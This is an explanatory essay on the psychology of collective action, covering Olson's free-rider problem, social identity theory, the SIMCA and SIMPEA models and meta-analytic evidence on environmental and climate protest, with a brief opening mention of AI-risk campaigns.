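# Social identity, group efficacy and collective action in environmental movements, and what they imply for AI risk

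## Why would anyone join a campaign that their own effort cannot decide?

Collective action is what people do as members of a group, such as marching, petitioning or lobbying, to improve the group's situation or advance its cause. Social psychologists explain who takes part mainly by how far people see themselves as members of the group, how unjust they find its situation, and whether they believe the group can succeed. Much of the recent research concerns environmental movements, but it also bears on campaigns about the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, whose organisers likewise need a public willing to act.

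Suppose a woman who wants her government to cut emissions faster is deciding whether to attend a climate march. She would have to give up a free Saturday and buy a train ticket. If the march helps to change the law, she will live under the new law whether or not she went. The organisers expect 50,000 people, so nobody will notice whether the crowd has one more person.

### The free-rider problem

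Economists call her predicament a free-rider problem. Its best-known statement is Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to advance it, although social scientists had commonly assumed they would because each stood to gain. Success is a public good, meaning that once the group has won it, nobody can practicably withhold it from the members who did nothing. Only those who take part bear the burden, and in a large group one person's effort has no noticeable effect on the result. Olson concluded that rational members will not take part unless someone compels them or separately rewards those who do, even when every member agrees on the goal and how to reach it. Elinor Ostrom later recalled that the argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

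Garrett Cullity's *The Free Rider Problem* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) gives three conditions under which the problem arises. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute; each member probably loses more by contributing than they gain from their own contribution; and one member's choice has little effect on what the others choose. The march meets all three. If enough other people go, the woman gets the new law even if she stays home, and if too few go, her presence will not change the outcome. Group size also matters a good deal. In an example from David Hume that Cullity cites, two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand neighbours could not manage it, since each would try to leave the work to the rest.

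Olson held that his argument applies to unselfish people too. A farmer who cares more about other farmers than about himself still has no reason to cut his own output to raise the market price, because his sacrifice would bring no perceptible benefit to any of them. Olson compared such a person to a man fighting a flood with a pail. The point matters for climate campaigns because many participants cannot expect to gain much personally. Cullity notes that the burden of emissions by people who are now old and rich will fall mainly on the young and on the poor of the future. An older marcher is acting largely for others, but on Olson's account her altruism does not make her presence any more effective.

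Friendship and conscience fit into the theory more easily. Olson called them "selective incentives", because they reward people who take part or punish those who don't. If the woman's friends are all going and would think less of her for staying at home, she has a reason to go that does not depend on the law. But Olson expected social pressure to work mainly in groups small enough for members to meet face to face, or in large groups that are federations of small ones.

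He also acknowledged that his theory did little to explain lobbies that speak for people other than their own supporters, or people who keep working for causes they admit are lost. For the latter, he recommended psychology or social psychology. The argument also might not apply to acts that take very little effort, such as voting or signing a petition, because people ignore effort below a certain threshold. In a footnote on utopian movements, he conceded that if the prize is large enough, even a tiny increase in its probability could make joining worthwhile.

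### Thinking as "we"

Olson's reasoning assumes that the woman asks what she alone can gain or change. The psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner wrote *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict* (1979) about hostility between groups, not as an answer to Olson, but it gives grounds for doubting that people always think this way. They placed social behaviour on a line between two extremes. At one end, people deal with each other purely as individuals, as old friends very nearly do. At the other, only their group memberships count, as is nearly the case for soldiers of opposing armies in battle. Intense conflict between groups pushes people towards the second extreme.

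In this theory, social identity is the part of a person's self-image that comes from the social categories they see themselves as belonging to. Members of a group must see themselves as belonging to the same category, have some feeling about that, and roughly agree on how to value the group. They don't need meetings or a membership list, so "people who are fighting for the climate" could be a group even though hardly any of them have met.

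Tajfel and his collaborators found that people start favouring their own group with very little reason. They divided participants into two groups on a trivial pretext, or in one study openly at random. Each participant then awarded money to pairs of other people, knowing only their code numbers and groups. Nobody could award money to themselves, and the groups had no history of hostility or conflict of interest. Participants still favoured their own group, although a wish to be fair also influenced their choices. Some accepted less money for their own group in order to put it further ahead of the other. In a later experiment by Turner, participants' own rewards were at stake, and they kept relatively less for themselves when the other recipient was an anonymous member of their own group rather than the other group.

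Critics suspected that participants were doing what they thought the experimenters wanted. Tajfel and Turner replied that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of the "appropriate" way to behave, and that the objection did not explain why competition between groups is so easy to set off. Dividing money in a booklet is very different from joining a march, and some of what the experiments found is only rivalry. But the experiments do give good evidence that belonging to a group of strangers can change what a person is trying to achieve, even to that person's own disadvantage.

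On this view, the woman can think about the march as "we" as well as "I". The movement's aims then become some of her own, and its strength becomes relevant to her decision. In-Mind's *Complementing Individualism with The Social Identity Approach* contrasts this with Olson's individual, who weighs costs and benefits, and argues that a shared identity helps people who have little power on their own to perceive, feel and act as a group.

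Caring about the movement does not make one marcher's contribution any bigger, so the farmer's problem remains. Committed members may take part anyway because they feel bound to, whatever the effect. *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (Van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008), a statistical synthesis of earlier studies, describes research in which identification with a movement brought an "inner obligation" to join its activities. Olson could have classed that obligation as another selective incentive, because the guilt falls only on those who stay at home, so the two accounts are closer than they look. They differ more over large groups. Olson doubted that social incentives would reach far beyond people who know each other, but Tajfel's participants favoured people whose names they never learned.

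Another reason Olson left moral motives out of his explanations was that nobody can prove the motive behind a particular act. Social psychologists try to get around this by asking people about their identities and beliefs, then checking whether the answers correlate with action.

### The main terms and how researchers measure them

Most studies present statements and ask people how strongly they agree. The sample items below come largely from two German projects. *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow* (Uysal, Martinez and Vestergren, 2024) studied willingness to join climate protests. *Coaching for a Sustainability Transition* (Hamann, Holz and Reese, 2021) followed members of student sustainability groups through a coaching programme.

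| Term | Meaning | Sample item | Source of the item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective action | What a person does as a member of a group to improve its situation or advance its cause | Willingness to "participate in a demonstration for ecological justice" | Uysal and colleagues |
| Social identification | How far a person sees a group as part of who they are and values belonging to it | "I identify with", followed by the name of the group | van Zomeren and colleagues |
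| Politicized identity | Identification with a group that exists to win a political change | "I identify myself as a climate activist" | Uysal and colleagues |
| Self-efficacy | The belief that one can do what is needed to bring about an outcome | "I, through individual actions, can promote sustainable development" | Hamann and colleagues |
| Group efficacy | The belief that the group can reach its goal by acting together | "We can achieve our common goals in fighting against climate crisis" | Uysal and colleagues |
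| Participatory efficacy | The belief that one's own participation adds to the group's chance of success | "I as an individual can provide a significant contribution" to the joint fight against the climate crisis | Uysal and colleagues |

People can have a strong social identification without a politicized identity. For example, a woman may identify strongly with women in general but feel no tie to the feminist movement. Van Zomeren and colleagues expected the tie to the movement to better predict whether she protests.

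Researchers use "efficacy" for different beliefs. In *Efficacy and Action*, Anspach and Draguljic (2025) define self-efficacy as the belief that one is capable of the action needed to produce an outcome. Hamann and colleagues point out that some studies measure whether people feel able to perform an action, while others measure whether people think their action can achieve the aim. The sample item in the table is of the second kind. The woman in the example may be sure that she can get to the march but just as sure that she cannot change the climate by herself.

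Group efficacy, which many authors call collective efficacy, concerns what a group can do together. A person who believes a movement is certain to win may still see no reason to join, because it may not seem to need her. For this reason, van Zomeren, Saguy and Schellhaas (2013), in *Believing in "making a difference" to collective efforts*, studied participatory efficacy (which they and others call participative efficacy) as a separate belief.

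### How to read the evidence

A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. By the convention that van Zomeren and colleagues follow, .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large. In the first survey by Uysal and colleagues, of 325 people in Germany, willingness to take climate action correlated at .72 with activist identity and at .29 with group efficacy. Squaring these correlations shows that willingness shared about 52% of its variation with activist identity and 8% with group efficacy. The .72 may be inflated, because agreeing that you are a climate activist is close to saying that you would protest. Three quarters of the respondents were women, their average age was about 25, and the researchers recruited them through social media, student mailing lists and personal contacts, so the figures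 may not hold for the wider public.

People who identify with a movement often also believe in its power, and a correlation cannot separate the two. Regression can, by estimating how one measure relates to action among people who are alike on the others. Researchers often report the result as a standardized coefficient, whose unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. For example, if identification had a coefficient of .30 (an invented figure), then of two people with the same belief in the group's power, the one whose identification is one standard deviation higher would on average score .30 of a standard deviation higher on willingness to act. In the German survey, that would be about 0.3 of a point on a five-point scale. When researchers write that identity "predicts" action, they usually mean a coefficient like this one, and they may have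 measured both at the same time.

A cross-sectional survey, which questions people only once, cannot show whether identity led to protest, protest strengthened identity, or something else, such as having activist friends, led to both. Panel studies question the same people again, so researchers can check whether those who identified more strongly at the start became more active later. This helps establish the order of events, but an unmeasured cause may still explain both. Hamann and colleagues questioned students before and after a coaching weekend and found that group identification and all three kinds of efficacy had risen. The study cannot establish that the coaching caused these increases, because it had no uncoached students for comparison. Only 165 of the 317 students who completed the first questionnaire completed both, and they may well have been the keenest.

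Experiments deal with this problem by assigning people to conditions at random, so researchers can attribute a difference in willingness to act to what they varied. The results can overturn what surveys suggest. In surveys by Uysal and colleagues, people who saw a greater future threat from climate change were more willing to take non-confrontational action, and people who expected arrest or police violence were more willing to take confrontational action. Two experiments by the same team found no causal link between these perceptions of risk and action. Such a null result is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the belief has no effect or that the experiment failed to shift it enough. Identity is especially hard to test because, as Van Zomeren and colleagues observe, people's attachments are often too settled for an experimenter to change. Some researchers therefore only remind participants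 of an identity they already have.

Many studies record attitudes or intentions, some ask people what they have done in the past, and few observe what people do. Van Zomeren and colleagues cite a study of Dutch farmers in which the intention to join demonstrations and blockades predicted participation well two years later. They still expected weaker effects for behaviour than for intentions, since illness, weather or work can keep a willing person at home. Hamann and colleagues found that students with stronger participatory efficacy reported more volunteering. But when the researchers counted the groups' Facebook events and posts in the 18 months after the coaching, the groups whose members had begun with stronger efficacy beliefs had not produced significantly more of either.

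## How does the social identity model of collective action explain who takes part?

Van Zomeren and colleagues proposed the social identity model of collective action (SIMCA) in 2008. In this model, identifying with a group is itself a motive to act, and it also strengthens two other motives, a sense of injustice and a belief in the group's power. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action*, a recent paper on climate protest, describes SIMCA as the most widely applied psychological model of why people take part in collective action.

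The three ideas came from separate research traditions. The work on injustice began with the finding that American military police were more satisfied than air corpsmen, although they were promoted more slowly. The police did not compare themselves with the airmen, so they did not feel deprived. Relative deprivation theory, which grew out of this finding, holds that people protest when they compare their group with another and feel that the difference is unjust. In the 1970s critics objected that inequality exists in almost every society, so it cannot explain why protest breaks out in some places and not others. They looked instead to organisation, resources and the prospect of success. The third idea came from social identity theory, which holds that people who cannot leave a low-status group, and who see its position as illegitimate and open to change, tend to identify with it and fight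 for it.

In some earlier attempts to combine these ideas, identity mattered only because it made people notice injustice. In others, identity and the weighing of costs and benefits were largely unrelated motives.

### The three paths

The direct path runs from identification to action. If the woman deciding about the climate march thinks of herself as part of the movement, she may go because that is what members do, even if she isn't especially angry that week or confident that the march will work.

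Identification can also lead people to act through a sense of injustice. A person must identify with a group before she can resent a wrong done to "us". Identifying with it leads her to compare groups rather than individuals, and to see her group's mistreatment as her own grievance. Her anger then gives her a reason to confront whoever is responsible.

The last way identity leads people to take part is through group efficacy, the belief that the group can achieve its goals by acting together. One person has almost no influence over climate policy, but a member of a large movement can consider what the whole movement is able to do. Van Zomeren and colleagues argue that a stronger identity makes people with little power feel more capable of changing things together.

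SIMCA links injustice and efficacy only through identification, which raises both. Other theorists had expected a direct link but disagreed about its direction. Some thought that great confidence in the group would weaken the sense of injustice, because change would come anyway. Others thought that people feel anger more strongly when they have the power to act on it. Lizarazo Pereira, Schubert and Roth (2022), in *Moved by Social Justice*, found some support for the latter view in surveys about the Black Lives Matter movement, which showed an unpredicted path from efficacy to anger.

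### How the path arithmetic works

Researchers express the strength of each path as a standardized coefficient. In an invented example that leaves out injustice, suppose the path from identification to efficacy is 0.40, the path from efficacy to action is 0.25, and the direct path from identification to action is 0.30. If two people differ by one standard deviation in identification, the stronger identifier will on average score 0.40 of a standard deviation higher on belief in the group's efficacy. Each standard deviation of that belief goes with 0.25 of a standard deviation more action, so the indirect effect of identification through efficacy is 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10. Adding the direct effect gives a total effect of 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40.

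If the paths are causal, an organiser's leaflet that raised belief in the movement by one standard deviation, without changing how attached people felt to it, would raise action by 0.25. A summer camp that raised identification by the same amount would raise action by 0.40, which includes the effect of campers also believing more in the movement.

Van Zomeren and colleagues estimated the model's path coefficients from 27 samples, totaling 3,084 people, in which researchers had measured identity, injustice and efficacy together. Identification had a coefficient of .26 to injustice, .19 to efficacy and .21 to action. Injustice and efficacy each had a coefficient of .28 to action. Multiplying along the paths gives identification an indirect effect on action of .073 through injustice and .053 through efficacy. Its total effect is therefore about .34, a little over 60% of which is direct.

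SIMCA fitted these data much better than three models based on the earlier theories, but this test was less demanding than it sounds. SIMCA uses five paths to reproduce the six correlations among four measures, and each of the older models left out a path that the data clearly supported, such as the one from efficacy to action. A good fit also doesn't establish the direction of causation. The same correlations are compatible with the encapsulation model (EMSICA), in which injustice and efficacy lead people to form an identity.

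### Why anger and politicized identity predict more

In some of the studies that van Zomeren and colleagues pooled, people reported how they felt about their group's situation, such as how angry or resentful they were. In others, people only judged the situation, such as whether their group was treated unfairly. Feelings correlated at .49 with collective action and judgements at .34, and the difference held after the researchers allowed for participants' age and whether the study was an experiment.

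Someone can agree on a questionnaire that a policy is unfair and then think no more about it, but anger is harder to set aside. In the theory of group emotions that SIMCA draws on, anger is a readiness to confront those responsible for a wrong. In 2020, Lizarazo Pereira and colleagues tested whether perceived injustice leads to anger, and anger to action, with 215 Black and White Americans. Participants who saw more racial injustice were angrier at the system behind it, and the angrier ones were more willing to act, whether they were Black or White. If the judgement that something is unfair leads to action through anger, then anger should correlate more strongly with action than the judgement does, because it is the more immediate cause. The judgement may still be necessary, since people rarely get angry about an arrangement they think is fair.

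Politicized identity, or identification with a movement, correlated more strongly with collective action (.43) than identification with the disadvantaged group as a whole did (.34). A gay man's attachment to other gay men may rest on friendship or shared experience and need not involve politics. Identification with the gay movement includes a shared grievance, an opponent to blame and some idea of what members ought to do about it.

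Attachment to the wider group can discourage some kinds of protest. Lucarini, Cocco and colleagues (2025), in *From who we are to what we are willing to do*, surveyed 587 people in Chile and 438 in Italy. They distinguished normative action, which stays within a society's accepted rules, from non-normative action, which breaks them. In Italy, where they measured both politicized and non-politicized identity, each went with more willingness to take normative action, partly because strong identifiers believed more in the group and in this kind of action. People with a stronger politicized identity also thought non-normative action more effective and were more willing to take it, while people with a stronger non-politicized identity thought it less effective and were less willing. The researchers had expected the latter result, reasoning that people who care more about the group itself than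 about a political goal worry about its reputation. In Chile, though, politicized identity also strengthened people's faith in normative action, which went with less willingness to break the rules.

### What two meta-analyses found

A 2008 meta-analysis by van Zomeren and colleagues pooled 182 effects from many studies. The average correlation with collective action was .38 for identity (64 effects), .35 for injustice (65) and .34 for efficacy (53). These are medium-sized by the usual convention, but results varied widely between studies, from −.23 to .82 for identity.

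The correlations depended partly on what people were protesting about. Injustice correlated at .41 with action against a sudden, specific grievance, such as a rise in tuition fees or a wind farm next door, but at .28 with action against a lasting disadvantage such as discrimination. The figures for efficacy were .39 and .25. Identity correlated about equally with both kinds of action, at .40 and .39. Van Zomeren and colleagues explain the lower figures for injustice and efficacy by arguing that people get used to lasting disadvantages, which may come to seem natural and are also harder to change. The comparison is rough, because many of the sudden grievances belonged to occupational groups such as students and farmers. Once the researchers took the type of group into account, they could no longer tell whether the kind of grievance made a difference to the correlation for efficacy.

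Agostini and van Zomeren (2021), in *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model of why people engage*, repeated the analysis on a much larger literature of 1,235 effects from 403 samples, with 123,707 participants. They added morality as a fourth motivation and again found medium-sized effects for all of them, with felt injustice and politicized identification among the strongest. The four motivations also predicted action by members of advantaged groups in solidarity with disadvantaged ones, so the model can apply to people who have not suffered the wrong themselves.

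Only the effect of identity varied with a society's culture, such as how collectivist or hierarchical it is. The evidence on culture is thin, though, because 29 of the 264 identity effects come from countries that the researchers coded as non-Western, and 69 come from the United States (online supplement, *Coding Western vs. non-Western*).

Both analyses separated what people said they would do from what they did, as the average correlations below show.

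| Predictor | 2008, intentions | 2008, behaviour | 2021, intentions and attitudes | 2021, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | .37 | .30 | .43 | .30 |
| Injustice | .36 | .21 | .39 | .25 |
| Efficacy | .36 | .25 | .40 | .24 |
| Morality | not included | not included | .36 | .35 |

In the 2021 data, identification shares about 18% of its variation with intentions and attitudes but only 9% with behaviour, and the behaviour measures often rely on people's memory of what they did. Of the four motivations, only morality shows no such drop, but its figure for behaviour comes from just ten effects. About four fifths of the effects in this comparison (692 of 871) concern intentions or attitudes. SIMCA is therefore much better established as an account of who is willing to protest than of who takes part.

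There is even less evidence on causation. *Coding Western vs. non-Western* reports that only 30 of 820 effects came from designs that could support causal conclusions. The six that concerned identity averaged .39, close to the figure for the other studies, but the 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from .21 to .54. In their 2008 analysis, van Zomeren and colleagues argued that reverse causation must be modest because studies that allowed causal inferences found effects about as large as those that did not. This was true of injustice and efficacy. For identity, the average was .30 in the causal studies and .41 in the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but it fits the possibility that protesting also strengthens identity. The causal category also included studies in which a predictor merely preceded action, which is weaker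 evidence than an experiment.

Selective publication does not seem to have inflated the averages. If journals had been rejecting weak results, unpublished studies should show smaller effects, but in the 2021 data the average correlation for identity was .50 in unpublished studies and .38 in published ones. The type of action made more difference. Identity correlated at .41 with non-violent action and at .26 with measures that included violence, while the drop for efficacy was too small to be reliable.

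When the researchers refitted SIMCA to the larger data set, the direct path from identification fell from .42 to .14 once they added injustice and efficacy. The indirect effects were .14 through injustice and .085 through efficacy, together larger than the direct effect. In the 2008 data, the direct path had accounted for the larger part of identification's effect. Organisers therefore cannot use these models to set a fixed figure for how much of identity's influence depends on anger or on hope of success.

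### Why researchers added moral conviction

Van Zomeren and colleagues' original SIMCA starts with people who already identify with a group, so it doesn't explain how outsiders come to join. An older man whom climate change will barely harm has no obvious group grievance, and neither does a White American at a march against racism. In *On conviction's collective consequences*, van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2012) added moral conviction to the model. A moral conviction is a strong and absolute belief about right and wrong that the holder considers self-evident and non-negotiable. People who see someone violate such a belief may come to identify with the victims, or with a movement that defends them, even if they belong to neither at first.

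In the extended model, moral conviction comes before the other three motivations. A person convinced that racism is wrong becomes more likely to identify with the movement against it, to feel angry, and to believe that the movement can succeed. In the analysis reported in *Coding Western vs. non-Western*, the path from morality to efficacy was the strongest in the model, at .40. The reason for this link is not obvious, since plenty of people think a cause is right but hopeless. People may find it hard to accept that a cause they regard as sacred could fail. Devoted supporters may also give favourable answers to any question about their movement.

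Adding morality helped to explain the other motivations more than it helped to predict action. The extended model explained 28% of the variation in efficacy, 21% in injustice and 9% in identity, which has no cause in the original SIMCA. It still explained about 27% of the variation in collective action. Agostini and van Zomeren's own version, the "dual chamber model", treats identity and morality as parallel sources of protest, each with a direct path to action (.24 and .18) and indirect paths through injustice and efficacy. It also explains about 27% of the variation in action. They judged it slightly better than the other models, although it did not do best on every measure of fit.

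Someone can be convinced that corruption is wrong without feeling personally obliged to march against it. Sabucedo, Dono and colleagues (2019), in *Axiological-Identitary Collective Action Model (AICAM)*, therefore preferred moral obligation, the belief that one must act on one's own values, to moral conviction. Their rival model adds obligation and political ideology to identity, anger and efficacy. They tested it in May 2017 at a demonstration in Madrid, where the left-wing party Podemos was calling for a vote of no confidence in the prime minister. Interviewers questioned 270 protesters and 261 people who were near enough to join in but had not. The model fitted the data well and improved on SIMCA. Unlike most studies in this field, this one compared protesters with non-protesters. But the protesters answered during the protest, when the crowd may already have strengthened their sense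 of identity and duty.

### Activists and sympathizers

SIMCA describes the same motives for veteran organisers as for people considering their first march. In *A Unique Motivational Profile for Activists*, Pliskin, Wermser and colleagues (2025) argue that activists develop motives by taking part that sympathizers have had little chance to develop. They propose adding empowerment and embeddedness to SIMCA. Empowerment is the feeling of strength that comes from acting together. It differs from efficacy because protesters can feel it even when they doubt that the protest will achieve its goal. Embeddedness is a person's place in a network of activists, which the researchers measured by asking participants how many of their friends were activists and how often those friends invited them to join in.

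One study compared 407 activists with 398 sympathizers during the 2015 protests against police violence in the United States. In the previous year, 72% of the activists had demonstrated against institutional discrimination, compared with 10% of the sympathizers. Adding embeddedness and empowerment to the model raised the share of variation in willingness to act that it explained from 44% to 49% among activists, but only from 52% to 53% among sympathizers. The coefficient for embeddedness was .23 among activists and a non-significant .07 among sympathizers. Contrary to prediction, empowerment was at least as strongly related to willingness among sympathizers (.15) as among activists (.12), so people may not need much experience of protest to feel empowered.

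Two further surveys covered only activists. Among 439 people who had joined the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, embeddedness and empowerment each predicted willingness to act with a coefficient of .31, and group efficacy no longer predicted it once the researchers included those two. The other survey reached 99 Jewish Israelis who opposed their country's occupation of Palestinian land. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated their group's efficacy at only 3.43 on average, but their willingness to act at 5.26. Neither efficacy nor empowerment predicted who was more willing, but embeddedness did, with a coefficient of .25. The sample is small, and the researchers built it by asking activists to recruit other activists, which tends to bring in people with activist friends. The survey still shows that people can carry on for years, 11 on average in this case, without much faith that they will win.

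Results for anger were also mixed. It predicted willingness among the 2015 activists and the Israelis but not among the 2015 sympathizers or the 2020 protesters, once the other SIMCA motives were in the analysis. This does not contradict the meta-analyses, which average over many causes and moments. In the 2020 sample, for example, nearly everyone was angry (the average was 6.03 out of 7), so anger could do little to distinguish the more willing protesters from the less willing.

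Pliskin and colleagues suggest appealing to sympathizers through identity, anger and efficacy, and keeping activists going through their ties to one another. All three surveys were correlational, so they don't show that this would work. Friendships with activists may lead people to protest, but those friendships also form through protesting.

### Do the predictors overlap with what they predict?

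A critic could say that SIMCA predicts willingness to act partly because the questions measuring its predictors overlap with those measuring willingness. The correlation of .72 between activist identity and willingness to act in the German survey by Uysal and colleagues raised this worry. The correlation was almost the same in the American surveys by Pliskin and colleagues, at .71 among the activists of 2015 and .70 among the sympathizers. Moral obligation has the same problem. One item that Sabucedo and colleagues used describes mobilising for better labour conditions as "a moral obligation to oneself", so it already includes the action it is meant to predict. They chose obligation over conviction because it is closer to behaviour, but a predictor very close to behaviour explains less about what causes the behaviour.

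Identity correlates less strongly with behaviour than with intentions, but the correlation is still .30, so identity predicts more than what people say they will do. This does not answer the objection, because a measure of identity that actually measured intention would also predict behaviour.

Identity measures that do not mention politics are more informative because they overlap less with measures of action. For example, a woman can report strong ties with other women without saying whether she will march. In the 2008 analysis, identities of this kind still correlated at .34 with collective action. The correlation for politicized identities was .43, so political content, along with any overlap it brings, adds less than .10 on average. Wording therefore cannot account for most of the link between identity and action, although it may well account for a good part of a correlation as high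 as .70.

Another problem is that the predictors overlap, so the coefficient for each depends heavily on which others are in the model. In the 2015 activist sample, politicized identification correlated at .72 with empowerment, and its coefficient fell from .36 to .18 when the researchers added empowerment and embeddedness. In the Israeli sample, it fell from .26 to a non-significant .12. When two measures are so strongly correlated, a regression has little information for separating their effects.

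Efficacy is the least open to the charge that it just measures general enthusiasm for the cause. In the 27 samples that measured all the variables together, it correlated at only .19 with identity and .12 with injustice. Enthusiasm and efficacy also differed among the Israeli activists, who were very willing to act but had little confidence in success.

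## What changes when the cause is the climate?

SIMCA fits most easily when one group has wronged another. Black Americans who protest against police violence, for example, can say who has suffered and whom they hold responsible. With climate change, these groups overlap. It harms people all over the world, including many who are not yet born, and most people in rich countries help to cause it whenever they drive, fly or heat their homes. The woman deciding about the climate march may have to count herself among the people who have wronged "us".

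It is also unclear who the opponents are. *Youth, personality and collective victimhood distinguish support for radical climate action* lists sceptical citizens, fossil fuel companies and obstructive governments as possible opponents. Supporters are just as mixed, ranging from radicals who want to dismantle capitalism to a large, moderate public who would not call themselves activists. People also disagree about who is winning. Many activists point to rising emissions, while some of their opponents think that green interests have captured governments. People who are unsure who their allies and opponents are may feel less of the loyalty and anger that SIMCA relies on.

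### How SIMPEA works

*A social identity model of pro-environmental action (SIMPEA)* (Fritsche, Barth and colleagues, 2018) proposes a model for crises of this kind, in which a shared threat can be enough to make people act together, even without an opponent.

Suppose a town floods. The residents first interpret what happened, which psychologists call an appraisal. They may attribute the flood to bad luck, or see it as part of a changing climate that their town contributes to. This appraisal produces emotions and motives, some personal, such as a resident's fear of losing her house, and others about the group, such as guilt over the town's emissions. These emotions influence the group's norms and goals. For example, residents who feel guilty are more likely to want the town to make amends.

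Whether a resident acts, by joining a campaign or just insulating her house, depends on how strongly she identifies with the town, what she thinks its norms and goals are, and whether she believes it can achieve those goals. Identification, norms and group efficacy also affect how she interprets the next flood, so the process is circular. Research on political parties supports this last link. *We need climate change mitigation and climate change mitigation needs the 'We'* (Masson and Fritsche, 2021) describes experiments in which conservatives, but not liberals, became less willing to accept that humans are changing the climate when their political identity was on their minds.

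In SIMPEA, people who feel helpless on their own also tend to think and act more as members of a group.

### What it adds to SIMCA

| | SIMCA | SIMPEA |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Identification with a group, or moral conviction in the extended version | Appraisal of an environmental crisis |
| Main emotion | Anger at injustice | Any emotion that the crisis provokes, including guilt |
| Group norms | Not a separate part of the model | Determine which actions identification encourages |
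| Opponent | Usually another group or an authority | Not necessary |
| Behaviour | Protest and other political action | Political action and private choices, such as buying local products |

Norms are the most important addition. A group's norms are the attitudes and behaviour that people regard as typical of its members or expected of them. Psychologists distinguish injunctive norms, which concern what members approve of, from descriptive norms, which concern what they do. The norm in a protest movement is clear, so identification alone predicts a good deal about what a person will do. Identification with a nation or a neighbourhood predicts much less. For example, deep attachment to a coal-mining town may make someone more willing to defend the mine.

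SIMPEA also covers more behaviour. Masson and Fritsche count buying local food as collective action if the buyer does it as a member of a group with a climate goal. This is consistent with social identity theory, but it makes collective action harder to observe, because two customers may buy the same food for different reasons. It also means that evidence about shopping or saving energy cannot show who will join a march.

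Fritsche and colleagues expect identification, norms and group efficacy to work only in combination, so each matters little if either of the others is very low. Their diagram shows the three multiplied together. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, one resident scores 0.9 for identification, 0.9 for norms and 0.1 for efficacy, while another scores 0.6 for all three (invented figures). If the scores were added, the residents would be almost equal, at 1.9 and 1.8. Multiplying them gives 0.08 and 0.22, so the second resident would be much more likely to act. An organiser would then gain little by strengthening the first resident's already strong loyalty to her town, because she thinks the town is powerless.

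This is also one of the least tested parts of SIMPEA. Masson and Fritsche found plenty of studies linking identification, norms or efficacy to climate action, but none that had tested all three together comprehensively. They also found relatively little research on group emotions. Guilt about a group's past behaviour made members more willing to make amends, for instance by donating to environmental organisations, but results were mixed for hope and inconsistent for pride.

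### Which group can be "we"?

In *It's Getting Dark, But We Will See*, Fritsche (2024) argues that people join collective action when their group seems capable of acting together. They need to identify with the group, believe that its members share a goal, see them already working towards it, and think that the group can make a difference. The groups climate campaigners might appeal to meet these conditions to very different degrees.

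Humanity includes everyone who causes climate change and everyone who suffers from it. But people rarely define themselves by a group that leaves nobody out, and very large groups find it hard to agree. In surveys, people who identify more with humanity are more willing to act on climate change, but experiments have had mixed results. In one, participants watched a video of a man dancing with people all over the world, and afterwards gave more consideration to what climate change would mean for Bangladesh. In another, protest posters meant to evoke a global identity changed neither participants' identification with humanity nor their intentions. Fritsche suggests that some of the posters undermined the message by implying that neglecting the planet is normal human behaviour. One included the words "we treat the earth as if we had a second one". This explanation is plausible, but he offered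 it after seeing the result, and it still needs to be tested.

He considers nations more promising because people are used to thinking of them as political actors. Nations also make climate policy. National pride can sometimes help too. *Climate change action as a project of identity* (Vesely, Masson and colleagues, 2021) cites research in which people identified more with environmental protection after comparing their own group with others that behave worse, such as other countries. But citizens of the same country may disagree about whether protecting the climate is part of what their nation stands for.

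Young people come closest to the wronged group in SIMCA, since they will live with more of the damage than those who caused most of it. Fridays for Future, the school and student strike movement that Greta Thunberg founded, drew on this generational identity. In the United States, young people who identified more with the Millennial generation were more concerned about climate change. But older people may conclude that climate action is someone else's cause. Masson and Fritsche propose presenting the young as part of a larger group, such as the nation, so that older members see the victims as their own people. They don't report an experiment testing this.

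An environmental movement has a clear goal and members who visibly act on it. But it is small, and people outside it may come to see protecting the climate as the activists' job. Opinion-based groups fall between the movement and the wider public, and consist of people who share a concern, whether or not they have joined an organisation. Fritsche thinks these groups also give people a sense of acting together, if governments let them form. He cites an analysis of 12 countries in which personal concern about the environment predicted political action more strongly where the state was less repressive. But repression also makes protest more dangerous, so this result may have little to do with how easily groups can form.

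### Which identities predict action

The evidence favours groups that already stand for environmental protection. Vesely and colleagues ran a series of meta-analyses covering 188 published papers and 414,282 participants. They separated groups associated with protecting the environment from neutral ones, such as a university, and also looked at attachment to a place.

| Identification with | Correlation with intentions | Correlation with behaviour |
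|---|---|---|
| Pro-environmental groups | .48 | .51 |
| Neutral groups | .30 | .15 |
| A place | .18 | .32 |

Identification with a pro-environmental group therefore shares about 26% of its variation with behaviour, compared with 2% for a neutral group. The difference is large enough to hold even if the estimates are quite imprecise, although only 11 of the 62 behaviour studies concerned pro-environmental groups. The behaviour ranged from activism to recycling and taking the bus. For collective action, Schulte, Bamberg and colleagues (2020) found an even higher average correlation of .63 across nine samples, in the first of the three meta-analyses in *Social identity as a key concept for connecting transformative societal change*.

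The figures for place are low partly because love of a place can lead people either to support climate action or to oppose it. Residents may oppose a wind farm because it would spoil the landscape, but support measures to protect the same landscape from climate change.

Vesely and colleagues also found that a purely individual identity, such as seeing oneself as a green consumer, correlated at .62 with intentions and .56 with behaviour. These correlations are at least as strong as those for identification with pro-environmental groups, so it is unclear how much the group itself contributes.

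*Social identity in environmental protection engagement* (Hrabetz, Kraus and Gruber, 2024) comes closer to isolating the group's contribution. The study surveyed 985 Germans interested in environmental protection, of whom 704 belonged to politicized groups such as Fridays for Future, 100 to traditional conservation groups and 181 to none. Members rated how strongly they identified with environmentalists in general and with their own group. Identification with environmentalists predicted both easier actions, such as talking to people about the environment (a coefficient of .27), and demanding ones, such as organising an event (.35). Identification with their own group predicted neither when the analysis included both forms of identification.

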